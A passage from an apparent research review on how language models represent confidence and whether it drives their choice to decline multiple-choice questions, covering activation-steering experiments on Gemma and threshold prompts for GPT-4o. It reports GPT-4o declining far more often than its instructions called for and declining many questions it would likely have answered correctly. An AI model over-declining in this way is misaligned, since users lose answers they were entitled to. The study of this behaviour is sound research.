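These results are compatible with stored confidence if a model evaluates its answer early and stores the result, and late components then push the stated number upward. This explanation fits a finding by Miao and Ungar, cited by Cacioli, that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie in perpendicular directions, so a change along one doesn't affect the other. Training with a scoring rule might then work mainly by weakening the late push. Researchers could test this by tracing the same components in one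 model before and after such training and checking whether the stored signal stayed the same while the push weakened.

### Whether confidence affects decisions

A confidence signal might affect only what a model says about its confidence, or it might also affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied how a model decides whether to decline a question. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of its chosen option, rescaled to correct for overconfidence. Because the answer is a single digit, this token probability is also the answer probability. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

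GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. The researchers had measured its confidence before declining was an option, so the decision to decline could not have affected the measurement. This confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o declined far better than their difficulty or wording did. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 0.77.

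GPT-4o wasn't very selective about which questions it answered, though. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and only 69.1% on the ones it chose to answer. These figures imply that it would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right. The prompt had urged it to be careful and to decline if no option was clearly correct.

To test for a causal effect, the team steered Gemma's activations toward high or low confidence. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. The team attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between the real options and the option to decline, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

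The experiment shows that the altered activations control whether Gemma declines, but not that they represent only confidence. The researchers found the steering pattern by comparing questions where Gemma strongly favoured a real option over declining with questions where it barely did, so the pattern may also contain a tendency to answer or decline. Gemma also picks the option with the highest probability, so shifting probability away from declining is almost the same as changing the decision itself.

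In a further experiment, the prompt told each model to decline whenever its confidence was below a threshold T. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence affected the decision. For GPT-4o on questions of average difficulty, the fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was:

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46% for switching from answering to declining. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%, so GPT-4o used its confidence but declined far more often than instructed. The behaviour also varied with the model and the prompt. Gemma rarely declined until the team reworded the instruction, and they left out a Llama model that had declined only 4% of questions when given the choice.

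Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in a separate step. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for the answer probability. However, it was worse than the answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports a similar result for Gemma on trivia. Stated confidence helped predict Gemma's verdict when it checked its own answer, even after accounting for the answer's token probabilities.

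In the multiple-choice task, Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in the confidence it later stated. In the trivia experiments, activations at the corresponding position explained only about 20%, and altering them had no effect on the rating. This is likely because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the possible answers, so the model can evaluate them before choosing one.

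These models were not specifically trained to report their confidence. If such training mainly corrects a late step in writing the number, it could make a model's reports more accurate without changing which questions it declines. Repeating the experiment on a model before and after RLCR would show whether its decisions about when to decline also improve.
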